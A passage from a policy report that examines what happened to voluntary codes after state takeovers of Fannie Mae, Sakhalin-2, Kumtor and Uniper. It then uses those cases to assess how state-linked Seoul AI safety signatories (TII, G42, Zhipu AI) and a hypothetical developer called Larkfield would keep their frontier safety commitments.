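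If Larkfield had a director like the one at Naval Reactors, she could halt the model herself. The defense secretary alone might be unable to remove her, since at Naval Reactors the energy and navy secretaries must agree to end a director's term early. A safety board could make the government explain to Congress, and perhaps the public, why work was continuing, but it could not halt the model. Neither arrangement would reliably stop a president who wanted the model, because he could reject the board's recommendation or tell both secretaries to remove the director. Congress could try to protect her from dismissal, but that protection would probably fail because the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the director of the agency that runs Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

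## What happened to voluntary codes at companies that states took over

No government has yet had to decide what to do with an AI company's safety framework, but governments have made similar decisions about voluntary codes in mining, energy and finance. In the most useful cases, the company published a code before the state took control, and its conduct afterward is on record. Such cases are rare because companies seldom announce that they have stopped following a code.

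Four takeovers are documented well enough to trace what happened to the companies' promises: the Sakhalin-2 oil and gas project in Russia (2007), the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (2008), the Kumtor gold mine in Kyrgyzstan (2021) and the German energy company Uniper (2022). Four cases are too few to estimate reliably how often voluntary codes survive, especially since codes that ended quietly are the hardest to trace. Each company was also dealing with a financial crisis, a war or a legal dispute, so a promise may have ended for reasons that had little to do with the new owner.

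### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In October 2000, while Congress was considering a bill to regulate the two mortgage companies more strictly, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae (2000) announced six voluntary commitments to reassure policymakers and investors that they were financially sound. The most ambitious was to issue subordinated debt twice a year. If a company fails, holders of this debt are repaid only after its other creditors, so they have a strong reason to watch for trouble, and a fall in the debt's price would warn everyone else.

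Freddie Mac had implemented five of the six commitments by March 2001 (Freddie Mac 2001). But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both later ran into accounting problems and suspended their subordinated debt programmes, according to National Mortgage News' *GSEs Renew Sub Debt Commitments*. Private shareholders still owned both companies at the time, so the state was not the first to suspend this promise.

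In September 2005 the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, replaced their voluntary commitments with formal agreements, which OFHEO (2005) called "enforceable commitments". A voluntary promise can hardly gain more legal force without a statute. Three years later the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) became the companies' conservator. Freddie Mac's *Form 10-K* for 2010 explains what FHFA then did with the agreement.

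| Promise of October 2000 | What happened to it in conservatorship |
|---|---|
| Issue subordinated debt twice a year | FHFA suspended it in November 2008 |
| Hold enough liquid assets to last three months without borrowing | FHFA monitored its substance through normal supervision |
| Run an interim stress test and publish the results | A permanent regulation had already replaced it |
| Publish monthly figures on interest-rate risk | Freddie Mac kept publishing interest-rate risk figures |
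| Publish quarterly figures on credit risk | Freddie Mac kept publishing credit risk figures |
| Obtain and publish an independent rating of financial strength | FHFA suspended it in March 2009 |

FHFA could do this easily because it controlled both sides of the agreement. It had taken over the old regulator's role in July 2008, and as conservator it also ran the companies. An AI developer's testing agreement with its own government's institute would have the same weakness after a takeover. Larkfield's agreement is with a foreign institute, so Larkfield's home government would control only one side.

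The financial crisis partly explains why the promise to issue debt was suspended. FHFA decided that even the companies' legal capital requirements would "not be binding during the conservatorship", according to its *Capital Classifications*. But the crisis doesn't explain why the suspension of the promise lasted so long. Both companies were profitable again by 2012, yet Freddie Mac's *Subordinated Debt Outstanding* lists zero for every year from 2021 to mid-2025.

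The promise on subordinated debt had probably lost whatever purpose it had. Researchers at FHFA found that the debt had done little to discipline the companies because investors expected a government rescue. Once the Treasury openly supported the companies, investors had even less reason to worry. The figures on interest-rate and credit risk were still useful to the government, which was paying for the companies' losses.

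The existing subordinated debt fared better than the promise to issue more of it. FHFA had the companies keep paying holders of that debt, even when they fell short of their capital requirements. Those investors had contracts, and a default would have unsettled the markets that FHFA was trying to stabilize. Nobody outside the government had a comparable right to demand new issues.

### The whale panel at Sakhalin-2

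In the early 2000s, Shell and two Japanese companies, Mitsui and Mitsubishi, owned Sakhalin Energy, which ran the Sakhalin-2 project off Russia's Pacific coast. The project's platforms stood near the summer feeding grounds of a small population of gray whales. In 2004 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and environmental groups, convened scientists to review the project. According to the IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group's *Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel (WGWAP) Archive*, IUCN and the company agreed in October 2005 to create a permanent panel.

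Russian law did not require this, but the banks financing the project had made the panel process a condition of their agreement, as three of the panel's scientists explain in a closing statement (Reeves, Donovan and Weller (2022), in *Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel*). The company had to follow each of the panel's recommendations or explain why it would not, and IUCN published both the recommendations and the responses. This resembles the Seoul commitment to publish changes and give reasons, except that here outsiders proposed the changes.

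In April 2007 Gazprom, which the Russian state controls, bought just over half of Sakhalin Energy. Russian officials had spent the previous months threatening the project's environmental permits. The three foreign companies kept the remaining shares, and Shell continued to provide technical help.

The panel continued for almost fifteen years under Gazprom's majority. In July 2007, it publicly expressed concern about the effect of noise on the whales (IUCN's *Concern over impact of noise on whales* (2007)). In 2009, Sakhalin Energy agreed at a panel meeting to cancel that year's seismic survey, in which ships send loud pulses of sound into the seabed to map oil and gas. The company had already planned the survey, according to BankTrack. Sakhalin Energy later signed a new agreement with IUCN for 2017 to 2021.

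The panel and its predecessors made 639 recommendations between 2004 and 2021, mostly to Sakhalin Energy. Reeves and his co-authors write that the company built much of the advice into its own standards, which often went beyond Russian requirements. Their most tangible example is the company's expensive decision to reroute a pipeline around a feeding area, which it made before Gazprom became an owner. The 2009 cancellation is therefore better evidence of what a state-controlled owner would accept.

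A subsidiary of the American company Exxon operated the neighbouring Sakhalin-1 project and never formally joined the panel. It also refused to combine its whale data with that of independent researchers in one database. A company with a state-controlled majority thus accepted more outside scrutiny than one run by a private company. The most likely reason is the lenders' requirement, which Reeves and colleagues say allowed "meaningful conservation efforts that otherwise may not have been pursued". The scientists had an interest in defending their panel, but Exxon's refusal to join supports their explanation.

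The panel disbanded at the end of March 2022, when IUCN's contract with Sakhalin Energy expired. This was probably planned before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February and Shell announced that it would leave the project. The panel had held its last meeting in November 2021, and its closing statement was finished four days after the invasion. The Russian government's decision to replace the operator did not cause the panel to disband, since AOG Digital's *Russia to Replace Sakhalin-2 Project Operator with New Firm* (2022) dates from July.

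IUCN's *Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel* (2016) describes the company's duty to take independent scientific advice as lasting for the duration of the project and the loan agreement. The project continued after March 2022. It is unclear whether the loans did, but if the company had repaid them, the lenders would have lost their leverage over it, and the war would have made it much harder for anyone to restart the arrangement. The panel hoped that a working group under Russia's environment ministry would continue some of the work, which would have replaced an outside check with a government one.

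### The Kumtor gold mine

The Kumtor gold mine, in Kyrgyzstan's Tien Shan mountains, uses cyanide to extract gold from ore. In May 1998 a truck on its way to the mine crashed and spilled nearly two tonnes of sodium cyanide into a river. IFC's *Kumtor Gold* describes how the Kyrgyz state owned two-thirds of the mining company at the time, while Cameco, a Canadian company, managed it. After a reorganisation in 2004, the mine belonged to another Canadian company, Centerra Gold, in which the state held shares.

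Centerra signed the International Cyanide Management Code, a voluntary programme for gold mines and the companies that make or transport cyanide. Independent auditors inspect each operation every three years. Kumtor's cyanide transport operation received its first certificate in 2012 and another in 2015, according to Kumtor Gold Company (2015). Its last known certificate dates from December 2018 (International Cyanide Management Institute, *Centerra Gold's Kumtor Cyanide Transportation Operation Recertified Under International Cyanide Management Code*, 2018).

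On 17 May 2021 the Kyrgyz government appointed an external manager to run the mine. Centerra remained the legal owner at first, so the arrangement resembled a conservatorship. Centerra started arbitration, and in a 2022 settlement it gave up the mine in return for the state giving up its shares in Centerra.

Centerra had signed the Cyanide Code as the parent company, and the signature stayed with it after the takeover. Centerra Gold's *Cyanide Management* shows that it remained a signatory and obtained certification for its Turkish mine in January 2024. Kumtor's certificate was due for renewal in December 2021, seven months after the takeover, and it is unclear whether the mine ever had another audit. The new managers may have continued to handle cyanide just as carefully, but outsiders could not be sure without an audit.

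Promises in the mine's own procedures lasted better. Kyrgyz authorities judge the mine's effect on water quality near the city of Naryn, about 230 kilometres downstream, where other rivers have diluted its discharge. Before the takeover, the company had also chosen to check its compliance voluntarily at a point just outside its concession. Kumtor Gold Company's *2022 Annual Environment Report* (2024) shows that the state-run company was still using that point, and reprints a map of the monitoring points from the 2018 report.

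At both points, average levels of aluminium, iron and manganese exceeded Kyrgyz limits, which the company blamed on natural conditions. Antimony, a toxic metal, exceeded its limit only at the voluntary point. The company cited Canadian consultants who had concluded that the amount was too low to do significant harm. Even so, a state-run company published an unfavourable result that it would have missed by checking only the official point.

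Kumtor was less open about its production. Centerra complained in 2021 that the new managers had published no production data since 25 June, and that output from June to September was more than 24% below plan (Mining News). Centerra was fighting for control of the mine, so it had an interest in making the new managers look bad. Kumtor later published its results for 2021. It also accused Centerra of cutting off computer systems that the mine needed for safety and monitoring, according to 24.kg's *Kumtor sums up operating results of first month of temporary external management* (2021).

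The gold trade put more pressure on the state than the Cyanide Code did. Kyrgyzaltyn, the state company that refined Kumtor's gold, was on the London Bullion Market Association's "good delivery" list. Major banks generally trade only metal from listed refiners, which must pass audits of how they source their metal. The association suspended Kyrgyzaltyn on 17 September 2021 (Engineering News' *LBMA suspends Kyrgyz gold refinery over responsible sourcing failures* (2021)), during a review that had begun because the refiner failed to deliver its audit reports for 2020. The association restored it to the list in May 2022 and closed the review (LBMA's *Kyrgyzaltyn JSC reinstated to Good Delivery List* (2022)).

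The settlement that the government and Centerra had announced a month earlier may have helped, but the refiner also had a clear commercial reason to satisfy the auditors. No comparable group of buyers is known to have demanded that Kumtor keep its cyanide certificate.

### Uniper's climate targets

Uniper was Germany's largest importer of Russian gas. When Russia cut deliveries in 2022, Uniper had to buy replacement gas at very high prices, and the German government rescued it by taking about 99% of its shares that December. The previous majority owner was Fortum, an energy company in which the Finnish state holds just over half the shares. Because a state already controlled Uniper indirectly, it is a weaker test than the other three cases of what happens to voluntary codes when a state takes over a company.

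In 2020, Uniper promised to make its European power generation carbon-neutral by 2035. Under German state ownership, it at first expanded that promise. Industry and Energy's *Uniper unveils Climate Transition Plan* describes a plan to reach carbon neutrality by 2035 for the company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys, and by 2040 for its suppliers' and customers' emissions.

In November 2024 Uniper moved the 2035 target to 2040. It blamed difficult markets and slow progress on rules for hydrogen, a fuel it had hoped would replace natural gas, according to MNI's *Uniper To Reduce Emissions by 55% in 2030 vs 2019 Levels*. It kept two nearer targets: ending coal power generation by 2029, and cutting its own emissions and those from purchased energy by more than 55% between 2019 and 2030. Like the Seoul text, the 2040 goal leaves the company plenty of room to change its plans. A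 Uniper footnote says that the goal includes offsetting, and that emissions from suppliers and customers will fall in line with markets, customer behaviour and political goals.

State ownership doesn't explain the delay very well. BP and Shell, which have private shareholders, also weakened climate targets in 2023 and 2024. Uniper says its direct emissions from burning fuel did fall by about 20% in 2025, to 11.9 million tonnes. That doesn't prove it produced energy more cleanly, because a company can also cut its own emissions by generating less or by selling a plant that keeps burning coal under a new owner. The European Commission made the sale of one of Uniper's coal plants a condition of approving the rescue.

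In June 2025, while under state ownership, Uniper also joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code whose members promise to respect principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption and to report on their progress (UN Global Compact's *Uniper SE*). Germany must cut its stake in Uniper to at most 25% plus one share by the end of 2028. A state owner may thus be willing to let its company make general promises, particularly if it hopes to sell the company later.

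### Larger comparisons of state and private companies

Studies of many companies are less likely to be skewed by what was unusual about one takeover, but most compare state-owned companies with private ones and don't follow the same company from private to state ownership.

Po-Hsuan Hsu, Hao Liang and Pedro Matos, in *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, compared ratings of listed companies in dozens of countries. After allowing for other differences between companies, they found that those with state owners did more about environmental issues. The difference was larger among energy companies and in emerging markets. They found a similar pattern for social issues, but not for the quality of corporate governance. They attribute this to a state having more reason than a private investor to care about harm to the public.

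Such ratings depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so they measure policies better than they measure results. The sample also excludes companies that a state has bought outright and removed from the stock market. If a state bought all of Larkfield, it would be one of these companies and would have no minority shareholders to ask questions.

In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how well several thousand public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States complied with environmental law. Publicly owned power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act, and those that did were about 20% less likely to be fined. Konisky and Teodoro argue that fines have little effect on public bodies, which can pass the cost to taxpayers or customers and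 can complain to politicians about the regulator.

The two studies are compatible. A government may push its companies to do more about a problem it cares about, but its regulators may still struggle to make those companies obey inconvenient rules. Larkfield's owner might therefore invest more in protecting the model weights than a private owner would, and still ignore a threshold it found inconvenient.

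State oil companies show how much it matters which state is in control. In 2014 Norway's Statoil (now Equinor) and Mexico's Pemex were among the first members of the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, a voluntary programme linked to the UN. Members report how much methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, escapes from their operations. The programme was relaunched in 2020 with stricter rules, under which companies are expected to rely increasingly on measurements rather than standard estimates. Equinor joined at the relaunch, but Pemex did not, and neither did Saudi Aramco or Gazprom, two of the largest state producers.

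Norway regulates methane strictly at home, and Equinor sells most of its gas in Europe, where buyers and officials care about leaks. Pemex had heavy debts and faced less pressure over methane. State ownership was therefore compatible with both staying in the partnership and leaving it. But both companies had belonged to their states for decades, so the partnership is better evidence of how long-standing state companies behave than of what happens after a takeover.

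### The OECD's guidelines for state owners

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, revised its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* in 2024. The guidelines recommend that a state set its companies' objectives openly and then leave managers free to pursue them. A new chapter on sustainability recommends that the state set clear expectations and that boards manage environmental and social risks and report on them reliably. These measures would help someone trying to protect a safety framework from quiet interference.

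The guidelines are only a recommendation, however, and they don't specifically ask a new state owner to keep the voluntary codes it inherits. The government could follow the advice on transparency and still abandon Larkfield's first promise if it openly told the company to pursue military capability and disregard its threshold. The guidelines also concern enterprises that do business, so they would offer little help once a ministry had absorbed the laboratory. The United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and Canada belong to the OECD, but China and the United Arab Emirates do not.

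### Why some promises survived

In the four takeovers, nine documented promises were in force when the state gained control, and five survived. The whale panel lasted nearly fifteen years, and Kumtor's voluntary monitoring point and three of the mortgage companies' commitments continued as far as their later history is known. FHFA suspended two promises, Uniper postponed one, and the fate of Kumtor's cyanide certificate is unknown. Five of the nine promises come from a single takeover, and a different choice of cases could easily change the proportion that survived.

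The codes that most clearly survived didn't interfere much with what the new owner wanted. Gazprom could produce oil and gas while listening to whale experts, and Kumtor could mine gold while testing river water. Even when the survey at Sakhalin-2 was cancelled, the company lost a season of exploration but kept producing. This is probably the most important explanation for why the codes survived, though the sample is too small to separate it from others.

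Pressure from an outsider the state didn't control also helped codes survive. The lenders at Sakhalin-2 could insist on the panel as long as the company needed their money, and Kyrgyzaltyn needed the London market. The regulator's agreements with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac seemed stronger as written, but once the regulator became the manager, they no longer protected anything the government wanted to change. Whether a promise is enforceable therefore matters less than whether anyone outside the government can enforce it.

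Outside certification is less reliable by itself, because every certificate or contract expires and the new owner can choose not to renew it. A parent company can also take its membership of a code with it when it loses the business, as happened with Centerra's signature. Certification seems to last when customers refuse to buy without it, as banks did with gold.

The evidence is mixed on whether voluntary commitments depend on keeping the same management. Shell's continued presence probably helped the whale panel, and IUCN dealt with the same company throughout. But Kumtor kept its monitoring point after the government replaced the person in charge, and the mortgage companies kept publishing risk figures after FHFA replaced both chief executives. Routine work seems to continue under new leaders if the same specialists still do it and nobody tells them to stop. Keeping the same specialists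 does not protect a decision that the chief executive makes personally, such as whether to release a model.

### What carries over to an AI company

All of these companies kept selling a product to customers after the takeover, and none became part of a defence ministry. Their experience is therefore most relevant if Larkfield becomes a commercial state-owned enterprise or goes into conservatorship.

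| Larkfield's promise | Nearest precedent | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No model above the threshold | Sakhalin Energy cancelled a survey | Larkfield would have to withhold the product its owner wants |
| 2. Publish the framework and explain changes | Freddie Mac kept publishing its risk figures | Larkfield's results may be secret for security reasons |
| 3. Access for the foreign institute | The whale panel advised Sakhalin Energy | No lender is known to require Larkfield to give access |
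| 4. Secure the model weights | Kumtor kept its own monitoring procedures | The state has a stronger interest of its own in security |
| 5. Testing by outsiders | Auditors certified Kumtor's cyanide transport | Customers may not insist on a test before they buy |

AI developers borrow heavily to build data centres, so lenders could in principle demand outside testing, as the banks did at Sakhalin-2. But those banks had leverage over Gazprom because the project needed foreign loans. Lenders may have less leverage over the US government, which could replace a reluctant lender's money with its own, as the Treasury did for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A smaller or poorer state would be easier to influence if it depended on foreign chips, cloud services or customers.

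Outsiders would also find it harder to notice a broken promise at Larkfield. Independent scientists photographed the whales near Sakhalin every summer, and anyone with access to the Kumtor river can test the water, but outsiders can't test Larkfield's unreleased model without the company's permission. If the new owner quietly stopped testing against the threshold or tested less thoroughly, outsiders might learn of it only from an employee or after an accident.

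The first promise has no real precedent among these cases. The whale panel asked Sakhalin Energy to change when and how it worked, and the Cyanide Code set rules for how Centerra could safely handle a chemical. Neither required the company to give up the oil or gold that had made the state want control. Larkfield's threshold would require its owner to give up the model, at least until someone found a safeguard that worked.

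## How state-owned and state-linked signatories have kept the Seoul commitments

Mines and mortgage companies are imperfect comparisons for an AI developer. Three of the twenty Seoul signatories are closer ones, because they already had state owners or investors when they signed. The government of Abu Dhabi owns the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). G42, also in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI, in Beijing, have both private and state investors.

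| | TII | G42 | Zhipu AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Abu Dhabi government | State and private investors, including Microsoft | State and private investors |
| Who chooses its leaders | In effect, the government | Its board, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser | Its board |
| Framework by December 2025 | No | Yes, from February 2025 | No |
| Published threshold result for a named model | No framework to apply | None in its first transparency report | No framework to apply |

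### The Technology Innovation Institute

TII is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. The council's secretary general, Faisal al Bannai, also advises the president of the United Arab Emirates, according to Computer Weekly's *TII's Falcon-H1 Arabic sets global standard for Arabic AI*. TII has no private shareholders who could object if the government changed its priorities.

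When the UK government announced the Seoul commitments, it named TII and Zhipu as examples of how widely companies had signed them. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, called the institute a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI and said it was committed to making its models open-source, according to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024). A developer can't recall a model once other people have downloaded the weights, so its tests before release matter more, and a promise to guard the weights means little.

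Signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025). Ten months later, TII was still on METR's list of those that had not, and it does not appear to have published one since.

TII has continued to release models. In January 2026 it announced Falcon H1R 7B, a reasoning model that anyone can download (TII, 2026). On 7 October it launched a language model for the Emirati dialect, a speech recogniser and a document reader (Al Bayan, *Technology Innovation Institute launches "Falcon Emirati" and Arabic AI models*, 2026, in Arabic). Of these three, the dialect model is the largest whose size TII gave, with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The most capable models are generally far larger.

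TII could reasonably argue that none of these is a frontier model, so the promise not to deploy a dangerous frontier model doesn't apply to them. Even its biggest release, Falcon 180B in 2023, was modest by current standards. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying a model's parameters (180 billion) by the pieces of text it trained on (3.5 trillion) and then by six, which gives about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. That is about 4% of the level at which the Californian, New York and Illinois laws begin to apply.

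The argument doesn't excuse TII from publishing a framework, because the signatories promised to publish one whether or not they had a frontier model. Magic, a small American developer of coding models, published a policy that mostly postpones dangerous-capability tests until its models reach a certain score on a coding benchmark. TII could have written something similar in a few pages. TII has therefore probably kept the promise about deployment, because its models are too weak to test it, but broken the promise about publication.

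### G42's framework and its first transparency report

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, has invested in the company. Microsoft calls G42 "the UAE's sovereign AI company", even though Microsoft owns a minority stake and its president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The UAE government could tell G42 what it wants without formally taking over the company.

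G42 published its framework just before the Paris deadline, with help from METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. The framework has thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the biological threshold, which a model can cross either by enabling someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon or by helping to design a new weapon with substantially greater potential for damage. G42 pairs its thresholds with four levels of safeguards on how people use a model and four levels of security for the model's weights. At the lowest security level, G42 may release the weights openly.

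As written, G42's framework is one of the more complete. METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements, including thresholds, security for weights, and conditions for halting development. Only six companies had all nine: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and G42. Naver had five and Cohere four, so G42 did better than two private signatories that are also some way behind the leading developers.

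METR checked whether each element was present but did not judge its quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave the twelve frameworks low scores for quality on 65 weighted criteria. They found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. They work at SaferAI, so neither they nor METR is a fully independent judge of a framework that their organisations helped to write.

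To check a model against its thresholds, G42 first runs it through benchmarks relevant to a dangerous capability. If the model scores lower than another organisation's model that an evaluation has put "definitively below" the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below the threshold too. It does in-depth tests only if the preliminary ones can't rule out a problem.

For a company that mostly builds smaller models, this is a sensible way to save money. But the presumption is reliable only if the benchmarks and the other organisation's evaluation are. It will also become less useful as models improve, because leading developers find it harder to show definitively that their newest models are below a threshold. G42 has a particular reason to be careful about biology, because its health subsidiary, M42, works with data from a national programme that had sequenced more than 500,000 genomes by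 2024, according to Microsoft. G42 acknowledges in its framework that there is less research on testing specialised biological design tools than on testing chatbots.

Four executives sit on the board that oversees G42's framework: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. They can investigate a breach and take it to the company's executive leadership committee. No outsider has a vote, which is also common at private signatories. At Cohere, for example, the chief scientist has the final say on whether a product is ready. But G42's executives ultimately answer to a chairman who is also responsible for national security.

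When G42 announced the framework, it promised annual external reviews and a transparency report that would share "key safety insights and risk assessments". The first report, *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), appeared in October 2025 and covers committees, staff training and a checklist of more than forty questions for AI bought from suppliers. According to the report, 92% of full-time employees had completed basic training.

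The report contains much less about the promises that matter most here. Eight months after publishing the framework, G42 still described external audits as a future step ("we will conduct annual external governance audits"). Its highest oversight council had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had done little. G42 gave no threshold result for any named model, including its Arabic language model Jais and K2 Think, a reasoning model it had released with an Abu Dhabi university the month before. Finance Middle East mentions a leaderboard on which G42 compares models on cyber, chemical and biological risks, but outsiders can't tell from a ranking whether any model crossed G42's own threshold.

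It is also unclear what the thresholds cover. The transparency report lists "autonomous decision-making risks" alongside biology and cyber, but G42's summary of the framework mentions autonomous operation only as a possible future addition. This may be careless drafting. If G42 did add a threshold, it should have published and explained the change, as Larkfield promises to do.

Some private signatories have gone further. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biology when it released ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies had more dangerous models, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole difference to G42's state links. But G42 could still have published a short result for each model, even if it used its shortcut to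 reach that result.

### What Microsoft can enforce against G42

G42 made another set of promises a month before the Seoul summit, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in it. The two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Microsoft calls it "binding" and says it gives assurances to the US and UAE governments. Those governments are not parties to the agreement, but they were closely consulted on the text. Microsoft says it also took suggestions from Democratic and Republican members and staff in Congress.

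The companies have not made the full agreement public. In late 2025 Microsoft listed the subjects on which both companies must meet or exceed US standards:

- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and the transfer of technology
- data protection and responsible AI
- checks on who their customers are

Microsoft adds that the companies have built a compliance system based on auditing standards.

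Microsoft is the most obvious enforcer. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that the agreement allowed financial penalties and that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London instead of relying on the Emirati courts. Most countries have joined a treaty under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, so Microsoft could pursue G42's assets in many places.

The US government has no obvious right to sue under the agreement, unless the unpublished text gives it one, but it decides who can buy advanced American chips. By late 2025 Microsoft had licences to ship the equivalent of 81,900 Nvidia A100 chips to the UAE, including 60,400 approved that September. Microsoft says it got the earlier licences largely because of its work to meet strict security conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department also authorised G42 to buy advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.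 If G42 let technology leak to China, it could lose access to the chips its business depends on.

The agreement therefore binds G42 much more firmly than its Seoul signature does. G42 promised specific things to a specific company, received money and technology in return, and faces a tribunal if it breaks those promises. The agreement would also be more likely to remain binding after a full takeover. If Abu Dhabi bought out the private investors, G42 would still be a party. If a ministry absorbed G42 and took on the contract, English courts might still be able to support an arbitration, because under Britain's State Immunity Act a state that agrees in writing to arbitrate is generally not immune from related court proceedings. Collecting money from the ministry would be harder.

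Microsoft's agreement with G42 mainly protects American technology. It comes closest to the fourth of Larkfield's five promises, on securing model weights. The term "responsible AI" might include a duty to test for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders can't tell. Nothing Microsoft has published suggests that G42 must hold back a model that exceeds the company's biological threshold.

Microsoft may also be reluctant to enforce the agreement because it plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, and the other company is close to the government there. The two companies could presumably also agree to change the terms without public approval, and the US government could likewise relax its licence conditions if it wanted closer relations with Abu Dhabi.

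### Zhipu AI and China's own safety commitments

Zhipu, which makes the GLM language models, grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its investors include technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and funds backed by Beijing, Hangzhou and other cities. Zhipu has its own board, and these stakes don't amount to government ownership, but city funds can also bring customers and contracts that a company wouldn't want to lose.

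None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A lack of dangerous capabilities is a less convincing excuse for Zhipu than for TII, because by 2025 Zhipu's GLM models were among the strongest that anyone could download.

In 2024, seventeen Chinese developers signed domestic AI Safety Commitments published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The first commitment, quoted in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, calls for companies to build risk management mechanisms, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risk throughout a model's development and use.

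This wording closely resembles the Seoul text, and a company could satisfy much of both with the same internal work. But a baseline that a company sets for itself is not necessarily a published threshold at which it must stop. Who issued the commitments also matters after a takeover. Two foreign governments announced the Seoul commitments, so a company that abandons them may embarrass its own government abroad. The Chinese state would find it easier to reinterpret or replace the domestic commitments, because one of its own institutes published them.

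State backing doesn't prevent a Chinese developer from doing the kind of work that Seoul signatories promised. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that did not sign the commitments, wrote a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses it to assess recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication. The lab thus did publicly what Zhipu had promised and not done. A research institute has less to lose commercially from publishing such results, which may explain part of the difference.

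### Publication rates, with and without a state behind the signatory

In its December 2025 count, METR gave no credit to IBM, which had only summarised its existing AI governance, or to Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Sorting the twenty signatories by state links and by country gives the following rates.

| Group | Signatories | Published a framework | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
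| State-linked | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| All others | 17 | 11 | 65% |
| United States | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| Outside the United States, state-linked | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Outside the United States, not state-linked | 6 | 2 | 33% |

State-linked signatories were about half as likely as the others to have published, but the gap comes entirely from the American companies. All three state-linked signatories are outside the United States, and the other signatories outside the United States did no better. Among those others, only Naver and Cohere had published, while Samsung, Mistral AI, MiniMax and 01.AI had not.

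Even without this problem, three cases would be too few to prove much. Three names picked at random from the twenty would include one publisher or none about 34% of the time. A new framework from either TII or Zhipu would raise the state-linked rate to 67%, slightly above the December rate for the others.

The result also depends on what counts as a state link. South Korea's National Pension Service holds shares in Samsung and Naver, and the French public investment bank has put money into Mistral AI. These investments give the state much less influence than Abu Dhabi has over TII, so leaving the three companies out is reasonable. Including them would double the state-linked group to six, two of which had published a safety framework, compared with ten of the other fourteen signatories.

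Counting published frameworks also doesn't distinguish careful ones from thin ones. G42 would get full credit for the framework it published in February 2025, even though it was slow to start outside audits.

### Size, distance from the frontier and local law

A company's size does little to explain whether it published a full framework. Samsung and IBM, among the largest signatories, had not published one, while Magic, a start-up, had.

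Distance from the frontier is a better explanation, at least for TII. A company that builds small models has less need for a framework and fewer specialists to write one. This may also account for Inflection AI, which largely stopped competing at the frontier after Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. But Zhipu had more advanced models than TII and still hadn't published a framework, while G42 published one before it had a model that clearly needed it. Being far from the frontier can even make publishing easier, because a company gives up nothing by promising to stop at a level of danger it doesn't expect to reach soon.

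Most of the twelve companies published their frameworks by February 2025, and California's law took effect only in January 2026, so local law can't explain the first wave. The companies may have seen regulation coming. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asked companies to adopt a safety framework and show it to the EU's AI Office. California's law has probably since made it harder for the large American developers to stop publishing. No comparable law at home requires TII, G42 or Zhipu to publish a framework.

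Under the EU's code, a company can also have a safety framework without publishing it. Mistral AI signed the final code in July 2025. If its models are powerful enough to fall under the code's safety chapter, it must give a framework to the AI Office, but it doesn't always have to publish one. Mistral AI could therefore have a detailed framework that regulators can read and still count as a non-publisher. The same might be true of a state-owned developer that reports to its government in private, although the state would then be both its owner and its regulator.

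A further explanation is that the three state-linked signatories differed in how much they needed American goodwill, and it fits them better than the other explanations do. G42 wanted American chips and an American investor, and a framework that looked like those of US companies could help it reassure Washington. Zhipu had little to gain from this. In January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris deadline, the US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist that restricts its access to American technology. TII also benefits from good relations with the United States, but has no comparable deal that depends on them. This is only a plausible reading of three cases, and none of the signatories has said why it did or didn't publish.

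If this explanation is right, the state behind G42 mattered mainly because it wanted something from another state. A government that took over Larkfield in a country with its own chips, money and customers would have less reason to appear to honor the company's pledges.

### Signing with the state already in the room

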